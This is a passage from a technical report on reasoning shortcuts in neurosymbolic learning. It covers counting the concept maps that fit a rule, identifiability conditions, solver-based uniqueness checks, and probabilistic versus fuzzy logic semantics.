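**Sum of two digits.** The condition a₁(u) + a₂(v) = u + v gives a₁(u) − u = v − a₂(v). As with XOR, both sides must equal a constant e. Since a₁(0) = e cannot be negative and a₁(9) = 9 + e cannot exceed 9, e is 0. The count falls from about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ to 1. The shortcut that swaps the two digits is among those eliminated.

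The table adds some other rules. Every row assumes full coverage except the last.

| Rule | Unrestricted extractor | Separate networks | Shared network |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two bits | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| XOR of three bits | 65,536 | 4 | 1 |
| XOR of four bits | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 8 | 2 |
| OR of two bits | 27 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of two digits | about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1 | 1 |
| Whether two digits are equal | about 7.6 × 10¹⁸⁵ | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |
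| Sum, 16 even-odd pairs | about 2.5 × 10¹⁸² | 1,296 | 36 |

For XOR, separate networks can flip any even number of bits without changing the label. A shared network must flip all of them or none, and flipping all of them preserves the label only when the number of bits is even. Restricting the architecture helps little with the equality rule, because any of the 10! one-to-one renamings of the ten digits preserves whether two digits are equal.

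Separate and shared networks have the same number of optimal maps for full addition, but not for smaller training sets. The ten pairs of equal digits are enough to determine the intended map for a shared network, but they leave 893,025 optimal maps for two separate ones. For example, the separate networks can read a pair of 1s as 0 and 2. In the graph test for sums, separate networks give a graph with 20 vertices, one for each digit in each position. Every edge joins a left digit to a right one, so there are no odd cycles, and only the limits of 0 and 9 can fix the readings. At most two components can contain the 0s and 9s they need, so separate networks need at least 18 pairs, compared with nine for a shared network.

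### A test with repeated values

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, asked which rules allow a shared network to learn the right concepts whatever images it receives. In their setting, each training example contains k images drawn independently from the same source and a label that the rule computes from the images' true values.

The hardest source is one that always supplies the same image. If its true value is c and the network reads it as c′, the rule receives (c′, …, c′) instead of (c, …, c). When both vectors lead to the same label, no training example reveals the mistake. Wang and colleagues therefore require that

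β(c, …, c) ≠ β(c′, …, c′) whenever c ≠ c′.

They call this condition M-unambiguity, where M is the number of images, and the 2026 overview calls it *k-unambiguity*. Addition and multiplication satisfy it, because k copies of c have the sum k × c and the product c^k, both of which differ for every c. XOR of two bits does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0. XOR of three bits does, because (0, 0, 0) has the label 0 and (1, 1, 1) has the label 1.

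The condition is also sufficient in this setting. Suppose that a digit network misreads a share R of images.

1. There are 90 ways to misread a digit, because each of the ten digits has nine wrong readings. At least one of these mistakes must have a probability of R/90 or more.
2. The images are independent, so all k of them involve this same mistake with probability at least (R/90)ᵏ.
3. By k-unambiguity, the predicted label is then wrong.
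4. The label error is therefore at least (R/90)ᵏ, and it can be zero only if R is zero.

Wang and colleagues prove that, as the label error approaches zero, the concept error is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error, and they use this result to derive how many training examples are needed. They also show that if the condition fails, a network with no label errors can assign the wrong concept to every image.

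Step 2 depends on the images being independent. If a source can supply a 4, it can supply two 4s together, so the training data eventually contain every digit paired with itself. MNIST-EvenOdd has no such pairs. Its rule is still addition, which passes the test, but 36 value maps fit its labels.

A rule that fails the test can still identify the concepts in a particular data set. Suppose the label is the left digit minus the right one. Every pair of equal digits has the label 0, so the rule is ambiguous, and a source that supplies only 7s would not constrain how the network reads them. But if all 100 pairs occur, the equation a(9) − a(0) = 9 forces the network to read 9 and 0 correctly, and a(u) − a(0) = u then fixes the other digits. Failing the test means that some source of images leaves the concepts undetermined, but a developer's own source may still determine them.

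He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, object that a vector of repeated values is often not a valid input to the rules. In a collection of correctly solved Sudoku grids, for instance, no row repeats a digit, so the vector (7, …, 7) never occurs and the rules' output for it does not affect training. He and Li instead ask whether the constraints imposed by the actual training examples have a unique solution. They assume that the network gives two images the same output exactly when the images show the same concept, which makes the shared value map one-to-one. This is a strong assumption, since only two of the 36 maps that fit MNIST-EvenOdd are one-to-one.

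Separate networks need more than k-unambiguity. Wang and colleagues give the example of a source that always supplies a 1 on the left and a 7 on the right. If the left network reads its 1 as a 7 and the right network reads its 7 as a 1, the sum is still 8. They rule this out by assuming that every network that training could produce has an error rate below some fixed bound less than 1, which they note a small set of labelled images can justify.

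They also require that the label changes whenever one network changes its reading of all its images. In one of their examples, one network reads digits and another reads the operator between them, either + or ×. This task fails the requirement because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, so the operators cannot be told apart using data that contain only 2s. Restricting the digits to 3 and above removes the problem.

### Training with and without separate encoding

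When Marconato and colleagues trained unrestricted extractors on the XOR of three bits and on digit addition, at least 82.9% of the models that fit the labels had learned a shortcut. With disentangled extractors, the share fell to 0% on both tasks for all three methods.

The result matches the counts, since the identity is the only optimal map for both tasks when the network is shared. Two-bit XOR could have given a different result, because the map that flips each bit would also have been optimal. Using separate networks could also have changed the result, since it left concept accuracy near 50% in the four-bit XOR experiment.

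The percentages leave out the runs that failed to fit the labels, so the experiment does not show that disentangled networks are easy to train. The XOR task was also simpler than reading images, because the network received the true bits directly as input.

Separate encoding does not make up for missing combinations either. The MNIST-EvenOdd models encoded each digit separately and still scored close to 0 on concepts.

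### When the concepts share one image

In digit addition, each digit has its own image, but in a dashcam frame the pedestrian and the traffic light are in the same picture. If each concept has its own network but every network receives the whole frame, the pedestrian network can still respond to red lights. Under the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", two such networks can learn any of the 27 optimal maps.

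To get the smaller count, a developer must first divide the frame into regions. According to the 2026 overview, this requires either true bounding boxes, which are seldom available, or regions predicted by tools such as YOLO and Fast R-CNN, which can introduce noise. If the division were perfect, the count for the rule with a green light, a red light and a pedestrian would fall from 823,543 to 1.

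Perfect cutting is a demanding assumption, however. Each region must contain the evidence for its own concept and none for the others. If a box around a traffic light also includes the crossing below it, the red-light network's input can include pedestrians. The tool must also send each region to the right network, so it must already distinguish traffic lights from pedestrians. It usually learns to do so from annotated images, which means the method still depends partly on concept labels from another data set.

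Separate encoding is also difficult when an object may be absent. If the tool cuts out a region only when it finds a pedestrian, it has already determined whether one is present, which the pedestrian network is supposed to determine. A fixed region, such as the patch around a signal, avoids this but works only for objects whose position is known. Other concepts have no region of their own, such as "road clear" in BDD-OIA, which means that there are no obstacles anywhere on the road.

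Even perfect regions separate objects but not the attributes within each object. Suppose the label records whether two of the 12 possible CLE4EVR objects have the same colour, shape and material. If a shared network reads each object as a whole and the data contain every pair, any of the 12! = 479,001,600 one-to-one renamings of the 12 descriptions fits the labels. If the reading of each attribute depends only on that attribute, only the 24 maps that rename values within attributes remain. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that disentanglement did not prevent shortcuts on Kandinsky patterns, a benchmark whose objects vary in both shape and colour.

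### Restricting the maps with labelled examples

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, restrict the maps by comparing each input with a few labelled examples. Their network turns an image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it as a point in space. The *prototype* of a concept value is the average embedding of its labelled examples. The probability that an image x shows the value c is proportional to

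exp(−‖f(x) − z_c‖²),

where f(x) is here the embedding of x and z_c is the prototype of c. Training adjusts the embeddings to satisfy the rules and, where there are enough labelled examples, to classify them correctly. The gradient from the rules favours the prototypes that the image is already close to, so an image of a 4 is more likely to move towards the prototype for 4 than towards a distant one that would also give the right sum.

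Their count of optimal maps relies on a *separability* assumption. It requires a one-to-one function σ on the concept vectors such that, for every input with true concepts g, the embedding for concept i lies closest to the prototype of σ(g)_i. Inputs with the same true concepts therefore always have embeddings closest to the same prototypes, although these may be the wrong ones.

Let H_i be the set of values of concept i that have a labelled example. The number of optimal maps is then the number of maps α in A that meet two conditions for every g in the support:

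- β(α(g)) = β(g);
- α(g)_i = g_i whenever g_i is in H_i.

The printed formula joins the two parts of the second condition with "and" instead of "whenever". Read literally, the formula cannot be satisfied by any map when two values of the same concept have labelled examples, so the count would be 0 even though the identity map fits.

Separability explains why a single labelled image can be enough. When a value has only one labelled image, its prototype is that image's embedding, so the image is at distance zero from the right prototype. If each object has its own encoder, separability then implies that all other images of that value are also nearest to that prototype. Labelling one image therefore has the same effect on the count as labelling every image of that value.

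For the XOR of two bits with a shared encoder, one labelled 0 rules out the flip and leaves only the intended map. In MNIST-EvenOdd, one labelled 4 and one labelled 9 reduce the 36 maps to 1. The formula does not require σ to be one-to-one. If it did, only two maps would remain before any labelling, and a single labelled digit would identify the intended one.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia state that their design is disentangled by construction if the concepts are independent, because it has a separate embedding function for each concept. However, each function takes the whole input, so its output can depend on other concepts unless the input is already divided into objects. Without that division, a labelled image determines the concept map only for the combination of concepts it shows.

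Whether training produces separable embeddings is an empirical question. On MNIST-EvenOdd, with one labelled image per digit, prototypes raised the concept F1 score from 4% to 96% for DeepProbLog, from 4% to 98% for the Semantic Loss, and from 5% to 95% for Logic Tensor Networks. Pre-training ordinary networks on the same images and more than 150 altered copies gave scores of only 55%, 42% and 39%, respectively. Labelling every 4 and 9 in the training set gave 1%, 22% and 12%.

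The benefit shrinks when some values have no labelled example. Kand-Logic is a task in which the network must recognise the shapes and colours of simple figures. On this task, DeepProbLog with prototypes had a concept score of 94% when every value had a labelled image, 65% when one had none, and 42% when two had none. This fits the formula, which does not directly constrain unlabelled values.

In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) report results that bear on the separability assumption, though they derive no new count. They replaced the usual rule-based loss with a search among digit pairs that agree with the label, guided by one labelled image per digit. Digit accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd was 96%, compared with 27% for an earlier search method without labelled images. When they trained Andolfi and Giunchiglia's prototypes with the Semantic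 Loss, accuracy averaged 85% with a standard deviation of 17 points. They attribute this to runs that collapsed into shortcuts. One labelled image per digit therefore does not guarantee separable embeddings.

Driving scenes are even harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated all 21 concepts in 126 BDD-OIA images. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 8% to 16%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. They also lowered its collapse score from 0.82 to 0.35, so the model left fewer concept values unused. The 2026 overview notes that meaningful prototypes are hard to define when concepts are highly entangled or have no clear visual form.

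## Checking uniqueness with a solver

Sums and XOR are regular enough that a person can count the optimal maps with a short argument. For less regular tasks, such as traffic rules with 21 concepts and four possible actions, a developer can write the conditions on the concept map as a logical formula and give it to a solver, a program that searches systematically for solutions. The developer needs the knowledge base, the concept combinations in the training data and an assumption about what the extractor can do, but does not need a trained network.

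### Estimating how many maps fit

Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark collection, rsbench, includes a tool called countrss, which represents a concept map as a matrix of zeros and ones. Each row stands for a true value and each column for a learned one. A 1 means that the extractor reads that true value as that learned value. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this in their 2026 overview with the driving example. The matrix below represents a map that swaps pedestrians and red lights.

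| True value | Read as "red light" | Read as "no red light" | Read as "pedestrian" | Read as "no pedestrian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No red light | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No pedestrian | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each entry becomes a true-or-false variable in a propositional formula, which joins four conditions:

1. Every true value has exactly one learned value, so each row contains a single 1.
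2. Each true concept determines exactly one learned concept. In the strictest setting, no two true concepts determine the same one.
3. For every concept vector in the support, the learned vector is the one that the matrix produces.
4. The knowledge base gives each learned vector the same label as the true vector.

Every solution of the formula is an optimal map. For pedestrians and red lights in the strictest setting, the first two conditions allow 2! × 4² = 32 matrices. If all four scenes occur in the data, only the identity and the swap satisfy the other two conditions. A matrix that maps red lights correctly but always outputs "no pedestrian" fails on the scene with a pedestrian and no red light. The solution count includes the intended map, so a count of 1 means there are no shortcuts. Users can also add concept labels as further conditions.

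Model counting, or #SAT, is the problem of counting the solutions of a propositional formula. The tool can count exactly on small tasks, such as the XOR of three bits. For larger tasks it uses ApproxMC, which estimates the count by random hashing. ApproxMC adds random conditions to the formula, each removing about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to count directly. It then scales that count up to estimate the total.

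The user chooses two numbers, ε and δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies within a factor of 1 + ε of the true count. (The overview gives this probability as δ, but δ usually denotes the chance of failure.) With ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, a true count of 1,000 leads to an estimate between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. If ε is below 1, the ranges for true counts of 1 and 2 share no whole number, so the guarantee also distinguishes between these counts. An estimate of 1 can still be wrong with probability up to δ, so it is strong evidence of uniqueness but not a proof.

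The guarantee covers only the maps that the matrix can represent. Marconato and colleagues note that the encoding assumes a disentangled extractor, because otherwise the formula would have far too many variables for current solvers. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, the matrix has 42 rows and 42 columns, or 1,764 entries. A matrix for unrestricted maps would need a row and a column for each of the 2²¹ concept vectors, or about 4.4 trillion entries.

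A small count therefore does not rule out unintended concept maps when the extractor reads the whole image. For the rule "stop for a pedestrian or a red light", there are 2 optimal maps in the strict setting but 27 for an unrestricted extractor. The 25 maps that the strict setting leaves out include one that reports a red light for either hazard.

The tool also requires each input to have one true concept vector and each concept vector to have one label. Bortolotti and colleagues state that every task in rsbench except BDD-OIA meets these conditions, but the 2026 overview, by several of the same researchers, lists BDD-OIA as meeting both. Anyone who runs the count on real photographs first has to check whether their own data meet both conditions.

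### Searching for a second map

A developer can check whether the concepts are identifiable without counting the rival maps, because one rival is enough to show that they are not. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino search for a rival with *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which the user describes what a solution must look like and a solver, in this case clingo, lists the solutions.

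The procedure has six steps. In the example with four outputs, the labels of n₀ and n₃ must add up to 3, and so must those of n₁ and n₂.

1. Declare the outputs n₀ to n₃ and the concept labels 0 to 3.
2. Require every output to have exactly one label. An optional rule also requires every label to appear exactly once, which restricts the search to bijections.
3. Write each constraint as a prohibition. The first equation becomes `:- value(n0,V0), value(n3,V3), V0+V3 != 3.` This line excludes every mapping in which the labels of n₀ and n₃ do not add up to 3.
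4. Check the intended mapping against every constraint. If it violates one, stop and report an error, because the constraints or the intended mapping must be wrong.
5. Prohibit the intended mapping. The prohibition applies only to the complete combination (0, 1, 2, 3), so a mapping that agrees with it on some of the outputs is still allowed.
6. Run the solver. Any solution is a shortcut. If the solver establishes that there is none, the intended mapping is unique.

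With the optional rule, the solver finds seven shortcuts for this example. This result has no probability of error, unlike an estimate from ApproxMC. A person can check a shortcut by substituting its labels into the equations, and "no solution" means the solver has ruled out every alternative.

The optional rule in step 2 restricts the search to bijections, so it can make a mapping look unique when it isn't. In MNIST-Half, for example, the restricted search misses the two shortcuts that merge digits. The paper argues that the restriction loses nothing when checking uniqueness, because a unique mapping has no alternatives, but this holds only if the search for alternatives covered all mappings. It is safer to leave the rule out unless something in the training prevents merging.

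The program gives each output one label regardless of what else is in the input. Like countrss, it therefore assumes that the extractor reads each object separately.

### Why the general problem is hard

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino classify three versions of the problem:

- **Deciding whether the intended mapping is unique is coNP-complete.** A rival mapping is quick to check once someone has found it, but showing that none exists is as hard as showing that a propositional formula has no solution.
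- **Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.** Any propositional formula can be turned into a task with exactly one shortcut for each of its solutions.
- **Finding the smallest repair is NP-hard.** If each available constraint fixes a group of outputs, choosing the fewest constraints that fix them all is the classic set cover problem.

The first two results use the same construction. For each variable in the formula, the task has two outputs, one for the variable and one for its negation, and two labels, "true" and "false". The intended mapping makes every variable true. The constraints have no effect on that mapping, but any other mapping must satisfy the whole formula. If making every variable true satisfied the formula, that solution would coincide with the intended mapping and would not produce a shortcut, so the construction adds a variable that must be false in any solution. The task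 then has a shortcut exactly when the formula has a solution.

These results concern the worst case. Unless widely held conjectures in complexity theory are false, no method is fast on every task, but a particular task may still be easy.

### Results on eight benchmarks

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino ran the check on eight tasks from rsbench, two of which this report has not yet described. In MNIST-Math, the model predicts the results of a system of equations whose terms are handwritten digits. SDD-OIA is a synthetic counterpart of BDD-OIA, with the same concepts and rules but computer-rendered traffic scenes. The table gives the number of shortcuts for each task, not counting the intended mapping.

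| Benchmark | Outputs | Source of the constraints | Shortcuts, all mappings | Shortcuts, bijections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | the rule | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | four sums | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | the sums | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | the equations | 4 | 0 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | 4 synthetic samples | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky | 8, reduced from 18 | 2 synthetic samples | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
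| BDD-OIA | 21 | 8 synthetic samples | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | 8 synthetic samples | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The results for MNIST-Half and MNIST-EvenOdd agree with the hand derivations from the sums in the training data. The results for the other four tasks in the lower half of the table are harder to interpret, for three reasons.

The researchers told the solver to stop after 10,000 solutions, so where they report "at least 10,000", the actual number could be 10,001 or many trillions.

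The second is the small number of constraints. For the tasks without digits, the researchers wrote two to eight samples by hand instead of using the training data, with each sample meant to cover a different part of the rule. Adding a constraint can only remove mappings, so the number of shortcuts under these samples is an upper bound on the number under the full training set. If the samples leave no shortcuts, the full data leave none either, but if they leave some, the full data may still rule them all out. For the two driving tasks, the count under eight samples is at least 10,000, the cap, but the count under the full data could be higher or lower than that.

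The third reason is that the Kandinsky count comes from a reduced version of the task. The original has 18 concepts, because each input has three figures with three objects each, and each object has a shape and a colour. The reduced version has two figures with two objects each, which leaves eight concepts. The paper describes its counts as upper bounds, but the extended version describes the Kandinsky count as a lower bound for the full task. Using few samples tends to raise the count and using few concepts tends to lower it, so the Kandinsky count of 3,455 is not a reliable bound in either direction.

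In CLE4EVR, shortcuts would remain with any amount of data. The encoding has four attributes for each of two objects, but the rule compares only colour, shape and material, so a mapping that misreads only the fourth attribute fits every label.

The researchers chose small sets of constraints because listing every true concept vector, as countrss does for full coverage, quickly becomes infeasible. The 18 Kandinsky concepts have three values each, which gives 3¹⁸ (about 387 million) vectors. They also give 5⁵ = 3,125 vectors for MNIST-Half, but this appears to be a mistake, since two digits from 0 to 4 form only 25 concept vectors. The number of ways to map five digits to five labels is 5⁵.

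Every run took less than 0.6 seconds, but that is weak evidence of how long a proof of uniqueness would take on a large task. When thousands of shortcuts exist, a solver finds some quickly. The hard case is a large task with no shortcuts, where the solver must exclude every alternative. In these experiments, the solver reported "no shortcuts" only for MNIST-Half and MNIST-Math, which have five and four outputs, and only among bijections.

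### Choosing which concepts to label

If the check finds shortcuts, a developer can add a rule, add training data or label some concepts. The solver's list of shortcuts helps with all three because it shows which concepts the current data don't determine.

For labels, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino analyse a learner who asks, for one output at a time, what its intended label is. Suppose that k shortcuts remain, so that there are k + 1 candidates including the intended mapping, and that there are r possible labels. Let Δ be the set of outputs on which at least two candidates disagree. The number of questions that the learner needs lies between two bounds:

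⌈log_r(k + 1)⌉ ≤ number of questions ≤ |Δ|.

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. No strategy can guarantee success with fewer questions than the lower bound, because each answer is one of r labels, so q answers can distinguish at most r^q candidates. The upper bound holds because the candidates differ only on the outputs in Δ, so asking about all of these leaves a single candidate.

In the four-output example, there are eight candidates and four labels, so the lower bound is ⌈log₄ 8⌉ = 2. All four outputs are in Δ, so the upper bound is 4. The paper's strategy, *uncertainty sampling*, always asks about the output that has the most different labels among the remaining candidates:

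1. At the start, every output has four possible labels, so the learner can begin with any of them. Suppose it asks about n₀, and the answer is 0.
2. The first equation now gives n₃ the label 3. Only (0, 1, 2, 3) and (0, 2, 1, 3) remain, so one answer has reduced eight candidates to two.
3. The two candidates disagree on n₁ and n₂. The learner asks about n₁, and the answer is 1, which leaves only the intended mapping.

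Asking about n₃ in the third step would have wasted a question. Starting with n₁ would also have left two candidates.

Uncertainty sampling needs at most the smaller of k and |Δ| questions if the learner has the complete list of candidates. On a large task, the solver can list only some candidates, and these may be too similar to reveal every disagreement. The developer can therefore rerun the check after each label until the solver returns "no solution", since only that result establishes uniqueness.

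The extended version also estimates that labelling examples at random takes about (|N| / |Δ|) × k log₂ k labels, where |N| is the number of outputs. This estimate is loose, since it gives about 20 labels for the example with only four outputs.

### Repairing a task automatically

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino also automate the choice of labels. Their greedy repair algorithm runs the check, takes any shortcut it finds, picks an output that the shortcut gets wrong, and adds a constraint that *pins* that output to its intended label. It repeats this until the check finds no shortcuts. Each pin removes at least one shortcut and never removes the intended mapping, so k pins are always enough.

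The table shows the average number of pins that the greedy algorithm and a random alternative needed when outputs could share a label. The researchers stopped each run after 100 rounds.

| Benchmark | Outputs | Greedy repair | Random repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | failed | 7.1, in 80% of runs |
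| Kandinsky | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | 21 | failed |
| SDD-OIA | 21 | failed | failed |

On all four digit and bit tasks, both methods used the fewest pins possible. MNIST-EvenOdd has 36 candidates and ten labels, so it needs at least two pins. One pin fixes the even digits and the other fixes the odd digits, as the concept labels for 4 and 9 did in the 2023 experiments.

A single well-chosen sum also removes all 35 shortcuts in MNIST-EvenOdd, so adding pins is not always the repair that takes the least effort. The algorithm cannot find such a sum because it adds only pins, but a developer can test a candidate sum by adding it to the program and running the check again.

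On Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, the greedy algorithm pinned every output, which amounts to labelling every concept. The rules and samples therefore did not help identify the concepts in those runs. A smaller set of pins might have been enough, since the algorithm does not look for the smallest one. The real training data might also need fewer pins, because it contains more information than the hand-written samples.

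The failures on SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR are harder to explain. The researchers attribute the SDD-OIA failure to weak constraints, with each pin removing too few mappings, and call it consistent with the NP-hardness of minimal repair. But the algorithm as published cannot run out of rounds on these tasks. Once it has pinned an output, every remaining shortcut gets that output right, so the next pin always goes to a different one. After at most 21 pins on SDD-OIA, or eight on CLE4EVR, every output has its intended label and no shortcut is left. The hardness result is about finding the smallest repair, whereas the greedy algorithm only has to find some repair. The failures therefore probably come from an implementation or encoding detail that the paper does not describe, and they do not show that SDD-OIA cannot be repaired with concept labels.

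## Probabilistic outputs and the assumption that concepts are independent

If a solver finds no second optimal map, it has ruled out only alternative maps that assign each scene a single concept vector. Real extractors output probabilities, so an extractor might fit every label while spreading its probability over several concept vectors. How the method computes a label from these probabilities determines whether the solver's result also rules out such shortcuts.

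### Mixtures of optimal maps

Probabilistic logic computes a label's probability by summing the probabilities of all concept vectors that lead to it. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues proved that, under this rule, any mixture of optimal maps is also optimal. Suppose an extractor outputs a₁(g) with probability λ and a₂(g) with probability 1 − λ, where a₁ and a₂ are both optimal. Both vectors lead to the correct label, so its probability is λ + (1 − λ) = 1. Each λ gives a different extractor, so two optimal maps produce infinitely many. One of the two maps can be the identity, so a task with a single deterministic shortcut has infinitely many uncertain ones. One such mixture is the driving extractor that splits its probability evenly between "pedestrian only" and "red light only" for every hazard.

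The same proposition also gives a converse. If each input has one true concept vector and each concept vector has one label, every optimum is a mixture of deterministic optimal maps. The mixture can be built as follows:

1. The correct label must have probability 1 for every g in the support, so α(g) gives probability only to vectors with the label β(g).
2. For each g, draw one vector at random from α(g). Together, the drawn vectors form a deterministic map.
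3. Every map that can arise in this way gives the correct label on the whole support, so it is optimal.
4. Averaging over all possible draws gives back α.

If the identity is the only optimal deterministic map, every draw produces the identity, so α must be the identity. For probabilistic logic, a count of zero therefore rules out non-deterministic shortcuts as well as deterministic ones. The converse requires determinism, since it fails in the earlier example of drivers who stop on 75% of empty roads.

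An unrestricted extractor has a zero count only if every concept vector has its own label and occurs in the data. The result is therefore most useful for restricted extractors, but the count must then cover the drawn maps. It does so for a shared network that reads each digit separately, provided that the images in an example vary independently once their digits are fixed. Suppose we choose, for each digit, any reading to which the network sometimes assigns positive probability. Any two of these readings can occur together, so they must lead to the correct label whenever their digits form a pair in the data. The chosen readings therefore form an optimal value map. In digit addition with full coverage, the identity is the only such map, so the network must read every digit correctly and with certainty.

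### A condition for other methods

Fuzzy methods do not add up the probabilities of concept vectors, so this argument does not automatically apply to them. Bortolotti and colleagues give a general condition, which they call *extremality*. Let β(c)_y be the score that a method gives to label y when the concept vector is c. Let λc + (1 − λ)c′ be the distribution that gives c the probability λ and c′ the probability 1 − λ. Extremality requires that

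max_y β(λc + (1 − λ)c′)_y < max( max_y β(c)_y , max_y β(c′)_y )

for every λ strictly between 0 and 1 and every two concept vectors whose highest-scoring labels differ. When the rules give each concept vector one label, the right-hand side is 1. The condition then says that a mixture of two vectors with different labels never gives any label a full score.

The inequality must be strict. The 2025 paper states the condition with "≤", which every method satisfies under deterministic rules because no score exceeds 1. But its proof uses "<", as does the restatement in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues.

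The identifiability theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues assumes extremality, one true concept vector per input and one label per concept vector. Under these assumptions, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, every model that reaches maximum likelihood learns the intended concepts. The theorem also covers models that learn the rules from data. Their concepts and values may have different names and still count as intended, as long as the learned rules undo the renaming. With fixed rules, the concept map must be the identity.

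The proof assumes that an uncertain extractor reaches maximum likelihood and derives a contradiction. It considers a concept map that mixes the intended map with some other map a:

1. There are no deterministic shortcuts, so a gives the wrong label for at least one g in the support.
2. The extractor may output g with certainty on some images and a(g) with certainty on the others. It then predicts the wrong label on the second group, so its fit is not the best possible.
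3. Alternatively, it may divide its probability between g and a(g) on the same image. These vectors have different labels, so by extremality no label gets a full score, and the fit again falls short.

This leaves a gap, because an uncertain map can mix more than two maps and need not include the intended one. Extremality compares only two vectors at a time, and only if their labels differ, so it does not exclude a method that gives a full score to a label that none of the mixed vectors has. This can happen in some fuzzy logics, where "if A then B" is fully true whenever B is at least as true as A. Suppose an extractor gives probability one half to (0, 1) and one half to (1, 0). Each bit then has a truth value of 0.5, so "the bits are equal", written as two implications, is fully true, although neither vector has equal bits.

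To close the gap, we can require the stronger property that a label gets a full score only if every concept vector with positive probability has that label. The argument based on drawing a map at random then works without change.

### Which methods satisfy it

Probabilistic logic has the stronger property because any probability placed on a concept vector with a different label reduces the probability of the correct label. If DeepProbLog mixes (0, 1) and (0, 2) with probabilities λ and 1 − λ, the sums 1 and 2 get those same probabilities, so neither sum has probability 1. Bortolotti and colleagues extend this reasoning to the Semantic Loss, Semantic Probabilistic Layers and Deep Symbolic Learning.

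The default operators of Logic Tensor Networks also have this property if the rule uses only "and", "or" and "not". The formula ab for "a and b" reaches 1 only if both values are 1, and the formula a + b − ab for "a or b" reaches 1 only if at least one value is 1. So a rule that scores 1 is true however the uncertain concepts turn out, including for every vector that the extractor mixed.

Extremality does not hold for every Logic Tensor Network whose operators come from a t-norm and its counterpart for "or", although the 2026 overview states that it does. Łukasiewicz logic is a counterexample. Its "or" is min(1, a + b). An equal mixture of (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives each bit the value 0.5, so "or" evaluates to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, even though (0, 0) has label 0.

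This failure can leave the concepts undetermined even when the count is zero. Suppose a shared network reads two bits, the label is their OR, and the data contain only the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Of the four value maps, only the intended one fits. Let p be the probability the network gives to 1 when the bit is 1. For the pair (1, 1), DeepProbLog gives the correct label a probability of 1 − (1 − p)², which equals 1 only if p = 1. The Łukasiewicz score is min(1, 2p), which is already 1 at p = 0.5. The loss is then zero, so training can leave the network giving 0 and 1 equal probability whenever the bit is 1.

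Gödel logic can fail as well. Its "and" takes the smaller of the two values, and an implication takes the truth value of its conclusion when the conclusion is less true than the premise. If the first bit is certainly 0 and the second has the value 0.5, then "if the second bit is 1, so is the first" has truth value 0, and so does "the bits are equal". With ordinary negation, "the bits differ" is then fully true, even though half of the probability is on (0, 0).

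Concept bottleneck networks, which learn a weighted layer from concepts to labels, do not satisfy extremality in general. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that these networks do when, for every concept vector, one label's weight exceeds all the others by a sufficient margin and the others are close together. In their check, a network trained on digit addition satisfied the condition for 95% of the pairs of concept vectors with different labels, and the largest violation was about 0.0014.

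### What models learn with and without shortcuts

Bortolotti and colleagues trained several models on two tasks, encoding each digit separately. The first task, digit addition, has no shortcuts. In the second, the label is only whether the sum is odd. A shared network given this rule has 2 × 5¹⁰ = 19,531,250 optimal value maps, because it can replace every digit with any digit of the same parity, or every digit with any digit of the opposite parity. The table gives the average F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, first for labels and then for concepts.

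| Model | Sum | Whether the sum is odd |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, rules given | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.43 |
| DeepProbLog variant, rules learned | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.07 |
| Deep Symbolic Learning, rules learned | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.07 |
| Concept bottleneck network | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.90 / 0.09 |
| Ensemble, rules learned | 0.76 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.30 |

For the models that learn their rules, the researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones before scoring. On the sums, models that predicted labels well also predicted concepts well, as the theorem predicts, but on the parity task label quality was almost unrelated to concept quality.

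The theorem applies only to a perfect fit, which a high label score does not guarantee. The concept bottleneck network in the table was trained with a small entropy term. Without that term, its label score on the sums was still 0.98, but its concept score fell to 0.74. Its average test loss was 0.26, compared with 0.11 with the term, so the network could have fit the labels better, although the F1 score did not show this.

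### One input and two independent concepts

Mixtures of optimal maps are always optimal in probabilistic logic, but a particular network may be unable to produce them. DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss usually assume that concepts are conditionally independent given the input, so the network outputs a probability for each concept and the method multiplies these to get the probability of a concept vector. For 21 yes-or-no concepts, the network needs 21 outputs, while an arbitrary distribution over all concept vectors needs 2²¹ − 1 = 2,097,151 numbers. Marconato and colleagues noted in 2023 that the two methods cannot express every mixture.

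Let p be the probability that the first bit is 1 and q the probability that the second is 1. If the label is the XOR of the bits and equals 1, its probability is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = 1 − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

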